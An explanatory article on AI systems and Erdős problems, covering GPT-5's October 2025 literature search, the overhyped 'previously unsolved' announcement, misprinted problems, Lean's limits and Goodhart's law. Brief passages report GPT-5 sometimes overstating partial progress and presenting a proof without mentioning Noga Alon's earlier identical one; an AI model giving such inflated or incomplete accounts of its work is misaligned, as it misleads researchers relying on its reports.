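# AI solutions to Erdős problems and named conjectures, and what they say about mathematical importance

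## Erdős problems, named conjectures, and why solving one counted as important

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who worked mainly in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. He published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions that he could not answer himself, now called Erdős problems. Since October 2025, when OpenAI made an announcement about ten of them, they have served as an informal test of how well AI can do mathematics. Companies, students and hobbyists have used AI to solve many of them. In 2026 AI also settled several named conjectures, unproved statements well known enough to have their own names.

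For most of the twentieth century, if nobody had solved a problem before, it was reasonable to infer that solving it mattered. Most of these announcements lead readers to infer the same about AI solutions. Whether that inference still holds depends on what kind of problems these are, and on who used to solve them and why.

### Erdős and his prizes

Erdős lived out of a suitcase for years at a time, staying with other mathematicians and supporting himself with small fees for talks. He posed problems in papers, letters and conversations, and often offered money for a solution. Ronald Graham, a mathematician and close friend who later ran the prize fund, said in Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017) that Erdős would set out a problem, admit that he could not see how to solve it, and guess whether it was a $25 problem or a $100 one. The harder he thought a problem was, the more he offered,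 and a few prizes were in the thousands of dollars.

In 1974 Erdős paid his first large sum, $1,000, to the Hungarian mathematician Endre Szemerédi for solving one of his problems. Decades later Szemerédi won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, largely for work that grew out of that solution. The biggest payment came after Erdős's death, when five mathematicians shared $10,000 for results on the gaps between consecutive primes. Erdős had thought the amount a little rash, and Graham covered half of it.

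For years, some winners of Erdős's prizes framed his cheques and hung them up instead of cashing them, according to *Ron Graham, 1935–2020* (2020), a blog obituary. After colour photocopiers arrived in the 1970s, people began to cash the cheques and display copies. Both the cheques and the copies showed that Erdős had thought the problem worth paying for.

The prizes are a rough gauge of importance. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who now keeps the main online list of Erdős problems, calls them a reasonable measure of how interesting or difficult Erdős found a question. Bloom adds in the site's FAQ that Erdős sometimes quoted different sums for the same problem, in which case the site shows the highest. A $500 prize also doesn't show whether Erdős had interest or difficulty in mind. In August 2026 Bloom picked out the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult. Adamczewski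 and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that his selection includes many problems that never had a prize and leaves out some that had large ones.

The prizes were also all or nothing. The $500 "happy ending" problem is to find the smallest number of points on a plane, with no three in a line, that guarantees some of them form the corners of a convex polygon with *n* sides. Erdős and his friends conjectured that the answer is 2ⁿ⁻² + 1. Graham admired a new result that came very close to that number and would have liked to reward it, but he told Quanta Magazine that if he paid for a near miss, he would not know where to draw the line.

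### The list at erdosproblems.com

For a long time nobody had collected the problems in one place. In 1998 Graham and his wife, the mathematician Fan Chung, published a book of about 200 from graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. The number theory problems stayed scattered through Erdős's papers. Bloom, who is at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten, so in 2023 he began collecting them. (Alexeev, in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, puts the launch around May 2023, while some later papers say early 2024.) He meant the list for his own use and had ChatGPT write the code for a website so that he could reach it from anywhere.

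Describing his hopes for the list, Bloom wrote that modern techniques might clear up many of the more obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" that would show the limits of present knowledge, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He expected a good part of the list to be solved once somebody looked, so he never presented all of it as great unsolved problems.

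Bloom describes his aim, to gather all the interesting Erdős problems, as personal and subjective. He includes any question that Erdős put on a published problem list or offered money for. A question usually has to make sense and hold some interest on its own, which rules out a "can this be improved?" at the end of a long technical lemma. Some entries come from other people, because Erdős liked their problems and repeated them.

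Bloom also rewrote Erdős's phrasing where he found it unclear or too long, and chose the most sensible reading where it was ambiguous. He asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content. The question on the site may therefore differ from the one Erdős printed, and either may differ from the one Erdős had in mind.

The site began with a couple of hundred problems and had nearly 1,000 by August 2025, when Bloom added a comment section under each one. A community quickly formed that included people outside universities. Wouter van Doorn, a customer service worker who had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics, became one of the most active commenters. Snapshots from four sources show how the counts changed afterwards: *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng,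 Trinh and colleagues, 2026), Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and the online tracker *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

| Date | Listed | Solved | Open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 | Bubeck and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 | Feng and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | Epoch AI |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | *Erdős problems in the AI era* |

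Between the first row and the third, the number of solved problems rose by 145 while the number of open ones fell by only 33, because Bloom added 112 problems in the meantime. In early 2026 the open count was higher than it had been the previous autumn. Judging progress by how many problems remain open therefore underestimates it. The solved count is also an imperfect measure, because it rises when somebody finds an old solution. Over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, before the rush of AI solutions, 111 problems moved from open to solved, and for some of them the proof was already years old.

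### What "open" means there

Bloom labels a problem "open" on the site when he believes it is unsolved, but he has not read all the literature. In his FAQ, he tells visitors not to assume that the label is correct, and to search the literature themselves before working seriously on a problem. Bubeck and colleagues say that, in practice, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

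That is a low bar, because the solutions are as scattered as the problems. Mehtaab Sawhney, who co-wrote that paper, spent some time on problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful question. He eventually found that a 1976 paper had already solved it. Its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", does not identify the problem.

It can also be unclear whether a problem is still open. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a discussion thread among mathematicians and programmers, Huschenbeth (2026) tried in February to count the open problems and found that the total depended on which labels were included. Three of the site's labels together covered 685 problems. About eight more were "decidable", meaning that a finite computation would settle them, though in at least one case the computation might be too large for anyone to run. Bloom replied that for many problems,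 when they count as solved is partly a matter of taste. For example, someone may prove a statement for all sufficiently large numbers but leave a finite, enormous set of cases to check.

### Unsolved, difficult, famous, important

A problem can have one of four separate properties without the others, though people tend to assume that an open problem is both hard and significant.

An unsolved problem is difficult if capable people try to solve it and fail. Its age is poor evidence of difficulty, since nobody may have worked on a question from 1960 until 2025. Feng and colleagues ran an AI system on the list's open problems and concluded that the ones it settled had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty.

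A problem is famous if many mathematicians know it. Fame makes the other labels easier to trust, because if hundreds of specialists know a question, one of them would probably have noticed a published answer, and several have probably tried to find one. A problem is important if the answer or the methods needed to reach it change what other mathematicians can do. People usually want to know this about a new result, but no database records it.

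One of Erdős's questions was both famous and important. In the 1930s he and Pál Turán began to ask about arithmetic progressions, which are evenly spaced runs of numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Suppose someone selects a thousandth of the whole numbers up to *N*, in any pattern. If *N* is large enough, must the selection contain a progression of ten terms, or of a hundred? Let rₖ(N) be the size of the largest set of whole numbers up to *N* that has no progression of *k* terms. The conjecture was that, for every *k*, rₖ(N)/N shrinks to zero as *N* grows. If so, any fixed share of the numbers up to *N*, however small, must contain a progression of any given length once *N* is large enough.

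Erdős paid Szemerédi the $1,000 for proving this. Erdős then wanted to know how quickly the ratio shrinks, and offered $5,000 for settling a sharper conjecture, now problem 3 on Bloom's site, that any set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains progressions of every length. The prime numbers are one such set. Leading mathematicians have worked on the problem for decades. Timothy Gowers proved a general bound on rₖ(N) in 2001, Ben Green and Terence Tao improved the bound for four-term progressions, and Bloom and Olof Sisask settled the three-term case of the $5,000 problem in 2020. This work is the best evidence that the original question was important.

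Problem 1043 is obscure. For any polynomial with leading coefficient 1, the points of the complex plane where its value has size at most 1 form a region that casts a shadow on every straight line. In 1958, Erdős and two co-authors asked whether there is always a line on which the shadow has length at most 2, along with fifteen other questions. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that the answer is no, with an example of a region whose every shadow is longer than 2.386. He did so in a brief aside between two theorems, relying on an earlier paper of his in German. Bubeck and colleagues note that even the published review of his article missed it, and Bloom's site listed the problem as open until 2025. If other results had depended on the answer, somebody would probably have found the aside much earlier.

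Both of these are "Erdős problems", a label that doesn't distinguish between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that the phrase suggests a uniform standard, as "Millennium Prize Problem" does, but some of the problems became central to whole subfields and others never attracted much attention. A problem's own name is more informative. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, which claims that for every whole number *n* above 2 the fraction 4/*n* is the sum of three different fractions with 1 on top, got its name because mathematicians kept coming back to it and needed something to call it. But a conjecture can get a name because it is easy to state and very hard to settle, even if little else in mathematics depends on the answer.

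### Why a human solution was good evidence

Until recently, almost every solution to an Erdős problem came from a person with other work to do. A serious attempt could take an expert weeks or months, and there were never many experts. Feng and colleagues say the right specialist could easily have answered any of the questions their AI answered, but those specialists had spent their time on other work.

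Before a problem was solved, a competent person had usually looked at it and decided that it deserved the effort. When Bloom picked the open problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field, he chose 68 out of 652, or about one in ten. (He was also selecting for difficulty, so the share of problems that are merely important could be somewhat higher.) Human solvers chose questions that they and their colleagues cared about, so they were considerably more likely to work on one of these problems than someone choosing from the list at random.

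Easy solutions also tended to go unnoticed or unpublished. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors seem not to have realised that they had resolved an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had already found the other simple solutions their system produced, perhaps as special cases of broader theorems, but had not thought them important enough to publish. If so, the solutions that mathematicians did announce and discuss were disproportionately the ones that seemed important. They were usually new as well, since according to Feng and colleagues it is very unusual for a human result to duplicate an older one.

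Hard problems were also valuable because they pushed people to invent methods. The best-known account of this is in a 1997 paper under Erdős's name, quoted at length on *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, a website that continues Chung and Graham's book. According to the paper, a well-chosen problem isolates an essential difficulty in a field and gives people a benchmark for progress. Some problems are "marshmallows", which give a moment's enjoyment, and others are "acorns", which demand deep new insights and can grow into something much larger. People often can't tell which kind an innocent-looking problem is. Graham actually wrote the paper, with Erdős's consent, and Erdős smiled broadly when he saw the draft, according to *Acorn and marshmellow in Erdös' paper*, a page on Fan Chung's website.

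According to the passage, decades of failure by the best mathematicians *may* indicate that a problem needs new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Still, Szemerédi's case shows what the optimists had in mind, since a $1,000 question led to work that won an Abel Prize.

Most of these reasons concern the people who solved the problems. They had little time, chose which problems to spend it on, and seldom announced trivial results. There is no such selection when an AI system can attempt every problem on the list in a week and its owners will announce any result. Solving an open Erdős problem is then weaker evidence of importance, even when the proof is correct and new.

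### Proxies, Goodhart's law and Lean

Solving a listed open problem is a proxy for producing important mathematics, much as exam marks are a proxy for learning. Anyone can check on a website whether a problem has been solved, but judging whether the work is important takes specialists and often years. The proxy works as long as the two keep occurring together, and they did so largely because of how people chose their problems.

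Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. If a school's funding depends on exam marks, teachers will drill pupils for the exam, and marks can rise without pupils learning more. Similarly, someone who wants to solve as many open problems as possible has an incentive to start with the easiest and most neglected ones, which are the least likely to matter. This can happen without anyone cheating. Tao has applied the law to AI and mathematics.

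Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A computer checks each step against the rules of logic, so a proof that passes is correct, barring a rare bug in Lean itself. This helps greatly with AI-written proofs, which can be long and persuasive yet contain a mistake only a specialist would catch. By 17 October 2026, contributors to the Erdős database had recorded Lean solutions for 318 of its 1,221 problems.

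Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement someone typed in. If that statement differs from what Erdős meant, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Feng and colleagues found that many entries on the list are flawed when read literally. Lean also does not check whether the proof was already published or whether anyone needed it.

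## GPT-5 and the ten "unsolved" Erdős problems, October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5, the company's newest language model, had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. All the solutions had already been published, and GPT-5 found them by searching the web. One executive nevertheless called the problems "previously unsolved" in a post he deleted within days.

### From one search to ten

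One evening that October, Mehtaab Sawhney, then at Columbia University, came across problem 339 on Bloom's site. He recalled in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that it looked too approachable to still be open. He had met such problems before and had eventually found solutions through Google. This time he gave ChatGPT a screenshot of the problem's page, and it returned a reference on the first attempt. People on the site's forum had been discussing the problem, apparently without knowing that anyone had solved it.

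Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, reported the find on X on 11 or 12 October (accounts differ). eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes him calling the model "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" problem 339 (his quotation marks) by realising that somebody had done so 20 years earlier.

Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently taken leave from his university to work at OpenAI. They asked GPT-5 about every problem that the site marked as open, nearly 700 at the time, and ran thousands of queries. In each prompt they gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress even though the site marked the problem as open. They ran some queries in the ordinary ChatGPT interface and others with software that sent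 many at once and had GPT-5 filter the answers. Bubeck and colleagues, whose November 2025 paper includes Sawhney and Sellke's account, expect that ChatGPT alone would have given similar results on any single problem.

The two mathematicians checked the references by hand and found them generally accurate. They saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. The search found published solutions to problems 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 903, 1043 and 1079, and to the second of two questions in problem 883. These are about one in seventy of the problems they tried.

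They also found partial progress on other problems. Sellke's announcement counted eleven of these and the November paper counts ten, because the find on problem 1041 was a misprint in its statement, which the paper lists separately. (The paper also contains a new proof, for problem 848, that combined an idea from GPT-5 with suggestions from commenters on the site. It was not among the results announced in October.)

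### How the claim grew

Sellke posted the results on X on 17 October, writing that he and Sawhney had "found solutions" to ten problems that were "listed as open". Both phrases were accurate, but readers needed some background to understand them correctly. "Found" can mean "located" or "worked out", and "listed as open" describes the problems' status on a website. An earlier post in the same thread had made it clearer that this was a literature search.

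Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote in his own version that GPT-5 had just "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on eleven others. "These have all been open for decades," he added. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* took "found solutions" to mean that GPT-5 had solved the problems, as most people would.

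| Date | Who | Wording | Was it true of the ten problems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 October | Bubeck | "solved" by realising it "had been solved 20 years ago" | Yes (about 339 only) |
| 17 October | Sellke | "listed as open" | Yes |
| 17 October | Weil | "previously unsolved" | No |
| 17 October | Weil, same post | "open for decades" | No |
| 20 November | Bubeck and colleagues | "previously published solutions" | Yes |

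Sellke's post described the problems' status on a website, and Weil's turned that into a claim about their status in mathematics. The ten problems described as "previously unsolved" had all been solved already. "Open for decades" had once been true of Problem 339, which was solved in 2003 after more than twenty years, but never of Problem 1043, which Pommerenke solved within about three years. The phrase may well have been right for most of the eleven other problems, but GPT-5 had found only partial progress on those, and they were not what made the post exciting.

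Bloom replied the same day. He called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found papers he personally did not know about. Demis Hassabis, head of rival Google DeepMind, wrote, "This is embarrassing." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that OpenAI's people had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

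Bubeck had also posted about the ten problems. The Decoder, a technology news site, criticised him for writing "found solutions" when he knew what GPT-5 had actually contributed. According to Marcus's *Erdosgate*, about 100,000 people viewed the post before Bubeck deleted it the next day and said that readers had misunderstood him. In a longer explanation some days later, Bubeck accepted that his posts had caused "unnecessary confusion". He wrote that he had been excited about tools that help researchers find and connect what is already known, and that his remark about "solving" Problem 339 had been "tongue-in-cheek".

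Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, did not believe Bubeck. Bubeck's first post gives his account some support, because in it he said outright that somebody else had solved the problem. But the post also shows that he understood the difference between finding a solution and producing one a week before he blurred it. His intentions matter less than Weil's wording, which was false whatever either of them meant.

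Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column on 22 October, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 for published work, and it gave them references to other people's papers; it was Weil who left those people out.

### Problem 339 and the paper that had solved it

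A set of whole numbers is an additive basis of order *r* if every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of at most *r* members of the set, with repeats allowed. The square numbers are a basis of order 4, because every positive whole number is the sum of at most four squares.

In 1980 Erdős and Graham asked what happens under stricter rules, when a sum must use exactly *r* members, all different. Some numbers can then no longer be made. For example, 39 is still a sum of four different squares, 1 + 4 + 9 + 25, but 32 is not, because the only way to make it from four squares or fewer is 16 + 16.

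Problem 339 is to determine whether, for every basis, the surviving numbers must have positive lower density. This means that for some constant *c* > 0, however small, at least *cN* of the numbers from 1 to *N* survive for every sufficiently large *N*, so the share that survives can't shrink towards zero.

The answer is yes. Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne (2003) introduced a new method in *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results* that settled this question and a related conjecture. The related result applies to any set of whole numbers, even one that is not a basis. If the sums of *h* of its members, with repeats allowed, have positive upper density, then so do the sums of *h* different members. Positive upper density means that the sums' share of the numbers up to *N* keeps returning above some fixed positive level as *N* grows. The entry for *Problem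 #339* now credits the three mathematicians with both answers.

Their paper was hard to find by searching, even though it ran to 22 pages in a well-known journal and its abstract stated the problem in nearly the same words as Bloom's site. The title mentions a proof of two Erdős conjectures but doesn't identify them, and it uses "restricted addition" for sums of different members, a phrase that does not appear in the problem. Someone could instead have looked through the works that cite Erdős and Graham's text, but there are roughly 700 of them, and the text is about 100 pages long and contains many other problems. Searching for "problem 339" would not have helped either, because Bloom assigned the number some twenty years after the paper came out.

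One database lists only eight citations of the 2003 paper, which suggests that little other work depended on the answer, although a proof can influence people who never cite it. The announcement didn't mention this, and presented Problem 339 as one of ten that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Solutions that did not mention the problem

The main difficulty with Problem 339 was finding the right paper. For some of the others, a person who had the right paper might still not have noticed that it contained the answer.

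Problem 515 is about entire functions, which are smooth functions defined on the whole complex plane. Erdős asked in 1961 whether, for every entire function *f* that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0. Roughly, he was asking whether *f* always grows fast enough along some single path to keep all of these integrals finite.

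A 1984 paper answers the question without mentioning Erdős or his problem. It deals with integrals of *e*^(−*F*), where *F* is a subharmonic function, one whose value at the centre of any circle is at most its average around the circle. If *f* is entire, log|*f*| is subharmonic, and so is λ log|*f*| for any positive λ. Setting *F* = λ log|*f*| turns *e*^(−*F*) into |*f*|^(−λ), the expression in Erdős's question.

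The result applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows a function to take the value minus infinity, because log|*f*| does so wherever *f* equals zero. GPT-5 helped Sawhney and Sellke find the passages that clarified the definition. It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27, so at least one person had noticed it before.

On problem 750, the search found partial progress, and GPT-5 added a short, easy step that an ordinary search engine could not have supplied. One version of the question asks for a graph (a network of points and lines) that cannot be coloured with finitely many colours without giving two joined points the same colour. Any *m* of its points must also include at least (½ − ε)*m* with no lines between them, for some fixed small ε. A 1982 paper had constructed graphs in which any *m* points include at least (1 − ε)*m* that split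 into two groups, with no lines inside either group. GPT-5 found the paper and pointed out that the larger group is big enough, since it has at least half of those (1 − ε)*m* points.

For problem 1043, GPT-5 translated and explained the proofs in Pommerenke's earlier German paper so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

Bubeck and colleagues conclude that finding these papers took "a genuine understanding of mathematics". Sellke and Weil are among Bubeck's co-authors, so OpenAI was judging its own product. The examples do support the narrower claim that GPT-5 could match a problem to a theorem by content even when the two shared little vocabulary. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was not involved in the search, told Scientific American that it was a mistake to call such models "just a search engine". He said that once or twice a model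 had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

### What the searches were worth

Bloom, who had made the most effective objection to the announcement, also praised the search. On the day he corrected Weil, he wrote that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough" without anyone describing it as something else. He later called the results "surprising and useful", as quoted by Metz in *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*, and said he would never have found the German paper on his own. He had spent more than two years collecting these problems and their solutions, so he is an unusually good judge of how hard the papers were to find.

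Timothy Gowers describes a similar experience in the November paper, where he writes that language models often help him find out whether a definition or observation of his is already in the literature. He found that GPT-5 rarely invented references, and that even the invented ones could lead to real and useful papers. According to The Decoder, Tao thought the most immediate use of AI in mathematics was speeding up tedious work such as literature searches. A search that takes minutes can keep a mathematician from working for weeks on a problem that has already been solved.

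Failed searches had some use too. Bloom, Tao and others began to post on the site when GPT-5 and similar models could find no solution to a problem. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the published literature probably contains no answer, but it should count as very weak evidence. Scientific American reported that by February 2026 AI had helped to change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved, mostly through literature search. Unless most of those problems were late additions to the list, Sawhney and Sellke's thousands of queries had missed dozens of published solutions.

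How people asked the question also mattered. The November paper reports that the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 to solve a problem about error-correcting codes. After several false starts, it produced an elegant proof of a lower bound. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier, which GPT-5 had not mentioned. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh conversation whether it knew anything about the problem, it named Alon's paper.

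## Solutions already in print and answers to misprinted questions

In October 2025, GPT-5 mostly looked up other people's answers. Over the next three months, AI systems also wrote their own proofs for problems on Bloom's list, many of them correct. But some correct proofs didn't settle an open problem, because the listed question was not the one Erdős had meant to ask or because somebody had published the answer decades earlier.

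### The two versions of Erdős 124

On 29 November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system from the start-up Harmonic, to produce a Lean proof for Erdős 124. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev described the problem as coming from a 1996 paper and open for 30 years. Bloom replied, in comments quoted on Hacker News, that the question in the paper is harder than the one Aristotle solved.

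The problem is about sums of powers. Pick a few different bases, none smaller than 3, and collect all their powers. For bases 3, 4 and 7 the pieces are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, then 1, 4, 16 and so on, then 1, 7, 49 and so on. Each piece can go into a sum only once, though the three 1s count as separate pieces. Carl Pomerance had observed that such sums can reach every sufficiently large whole number only if

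1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1,

where d₁, …, dᵣ are the bases. Bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. Erdős asked whether every choice of bases that meets this condition works.

The list's version of the question was whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of numbers aᵢ, at most one for each base dᵢ, where aᵢ has only the digits 0 and 1 in base dᵢ. This is equivalent, because such an aᵢ is a sum of distinct powers of dᵢ.

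In the 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li allowed only the powers from *d*ᵏ upwards, for any fixed *k* ≥ 1. With *k* = 1, the allowed powers of 3, 4 and 7 begin 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no selection of them adds up to 5 or 15. They also required that the bases have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in its collection of conjectures written in Lean, includes both versions.

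So the difference between the versions is whether the small powers, above all the 1s, are available. With them, the proof takes a few lines. Put all the pieces in increasing order, and suppose that the pieces so far add up to *S* and can make every number from 0 to *S*. If the next piece, *m*, is at most *S* + 1, then adding it extends the run to *S* + *m* without a gap. It is therefore enough to show that *m* never exceeds *S* + 1. For each base *d*, let *d*ᵉ be its smallest unused power. The powers below it add up to (*d*ᵉ − 1)/(*d* − 1), and *d*ᵉ is at least *m*, because *m* is the smallest unused piece of all. Adding up over the bases gives

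*S* ≥ (*m* − 1) × [1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)] ≥ *m* − 1,

which is what the proof needs. It even covers every positive whole number, when Erdős had asked only about large ones.

This argument needs the small powers to begin. Without them, gaps appear among the small numbers, and a proof must show that the gaps eventually stop. Google DeepMind's page credits Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the easy version and lists no solver for the 1996 version.

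In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Bloom explained where the easy version came from. Erdős had asked it on his own in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. Bloom suggested that Erdős may have known the easy argument, meant to ask the 1996 question and miswritten it. He called this pure speculation, and pointed out against it that the four authors never mentioned the easy argument in 1996 and so had perhaps overlooked it. If they had, Aristotle answered a question that Erdős meant to ask. The question was still easy. Bloom ranked it with competition problems and admitted that he had copied it onto the site without trying to solve it, so "open for 30 years" gave a misleading idea of how hard anyone had tried.

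Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, had asked for two checks before everyone "goes crazy". Somebody who cared about Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was right, and somebody should make sure the answer was not already in the literature. He thought a solution that passed both checks would be very rare.

### A misprint by Erdős

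The list had copied Erdős 75 faithfully, and the mistake was Erdős's own. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that joined points always differ, and an independent set is a set of points with no lines between them. The problem asked for an infinite graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, in which any *n* points include an independent set of more than *n*^(1−ε) points, for every ε > 0, once *n* is large enough. The whole graph would need uncountably many colours even though every large finite set of its points includes a large independent set.

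Aletheia, the Google DeepMind system that Feng and colleagues ran on the list in December 2025, found such a graph using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives graphs with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which the number of colours needed for *n* points grows as slowly as desired. Aletheia chose one in which any *n* points can be coloured with at most log₂ log₂ *n* + 3 colours. Points of the same colour form an independent set, so the most common colour gives one with at least *n*/(log₂ log₂ *n* + 3) points, which exceeds *n*^(1−ε) for large *n*.

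The proof was correct, and the listed question matched a paper that Erdős published in 1995. The team then learned from outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper by leaving out the condition that the graph has only ℵ₁ points. He had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and did so again in another 1995 paper. Lambie-Hanson's theorem, as Aletheia used it, does not limit the number of points in the graph.

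Another Google model answered a stronger question from the same faulty paper. The question asks for a graph in which any *n* points include an independent set containing a fixed share of them, and in the model's graph that share is at least a quarter. Its points are the pairs (*x*, *y*) with *x* before *y* in some enormous ordered set, and lines join each pair (*x*, *y*) to each pair (*y*, *z*). Given any *n* of these pairs, we can sort the elements at random into two boxes and keep only the pairs with their first element in box 1 and their second in box 2. No line can join two kept pairs, because their shared element would have to be in both boxes. Each pair has a one in four chance of being kept, so some way of sorting keeps at least *n*/4 of them.

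This graph has more than ℵ₁ points, so it doesn't answer the intended question either. The model's proof also contained an invalid step, which people repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis. The 1982 paper, which the model did not cite, already contained essentially the same argument.

A Lean check could not have exposed the missing condition, because whoever writes the formal statement copies it from the list. For Erdős 75, the formal statement, the website and the cited paper could all have agreed and still been wrong, so finding the error required someone who knew the problem from another source. A suspiciously easy proof can be a warning, as with Erdős 124, but the answer to Erdős 75 relied on a recent theorem and looked like serious mathematics. Such cases were common. In Google's December run, 50 of the 63 technically correct answers were to flawed or misread questions.

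### Erdős 333 on Christmas morning

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, met on a chat server about AI. In December 2025 they began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier than they were, according to Quanta Magazine.

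Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Erdős 333 on Bloom's site. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had fully autonomously resolved an Erdős problem that no human had resolved. A few hours later, a member of the Google DeepMind team, posting as KoishiChan, pointed to a solution in a 1977 paper that Erdős had written with one co-author.

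Erdős and Graham had posed the problem in 1980. Let *A* be a set of whole numbers with density zero, which means that the fraction of numbers up to *N* that belong to *A* tends to zero as *N* grows. They asked whether there is always a set *B* such that every member of *A* is a sum of two members of *B*, and the number of members of *B* up to *N*, divided by √*N*, also tends to zero. To produce every number up to *N*, *B* would need at least about √*N* members, because *m* members give at most *m*² sums, so the question is whether far fewer are always enough when *A* is sparse.

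It can't. In *Bases for Sets of Integers* (1977), Erdős and Newman considered sets *A* of *n* whole numbers whose largest member is *N*. They proved that, for most of these sets, *B* must have more members than the smaller of *n*/log *N* and √*N*/2. Their proof counts the sets *A* that a small *B* could work for. If *B* has *m* members, adding them in pairs gives at most *m*² sums, and *B* works only for sets *A* contained in those sums. The number of possible sets *B* of that size is also limited. When *m* is too small, all of them together work for only a tiny fraction of the possible sets *A*.

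The answer to problem 333 follows from the case *n* = *N*^0.6. Sets of this size contain a vanishing share of the numbers up to *N*, but *n*/log *N* is still bigger than √*N*/2 for large *N*, so most of them need at least √*N*/2 members in *B*. Combining sets of this kind at rapidly growing values of *N* gives an infinite set *A* of density zero for which no thin *B* works. Erdős and Newman did not write out this last step, but they remarked that results for infinite sets generally follow from the finite ones "by the familiar process of condensation".

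The answer came three years before the question. Erdős and Graham seem to have overlooked it, according to *Problem #333* on Open-access mathematical research insights, a website that reproduces the entry. Looking the theorem up in a database of reviews might not have helped, because the summary in Zentralblatt MATH's *Publications of (and about) Paul Erdös* gives the larger of the two quantities where the paper has the smaller, which makes the statement false.

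Aletheia had already found the answer in early December. It went through Erdős and Newman's argument and gave the reference in its last line. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature on problems marked as open more carefully. He wrote that he had now made this mistake twice and that it was "quite gut-wrenching". He also co-wrote Feng and colleagues' paper, which describes the false announcement as an honest oversight.

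### Erdős 1026, 281, 397 and 1089

AI-assisted work on Erdős 1026 went the same way: people announced it as new and later found that it duplicated published results.

Erdős 281, a sieving problem that Erdős and Graham posed in 1980, was harder to judge. For each number n in an infinite list, one chooses a remainder and strikes out every whole number that leaves that remainder when divided by n. Suppose the numbers left over have density zero for every choice of remainders. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for any positive threshold, there must then be a single finite stage of the list at which the density of the numbers left over is below that threshold for every choice of remainders.

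In January 2026 Neel Somani got a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro that the answer is yes. Terence Tao was impressed that the model avoided errors with the order of limits, which earlier models would almost certainly have made. He listed the proof on his wiki of AI contributions as "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" so far of a new solution by AI, as quoted on Hacker News.

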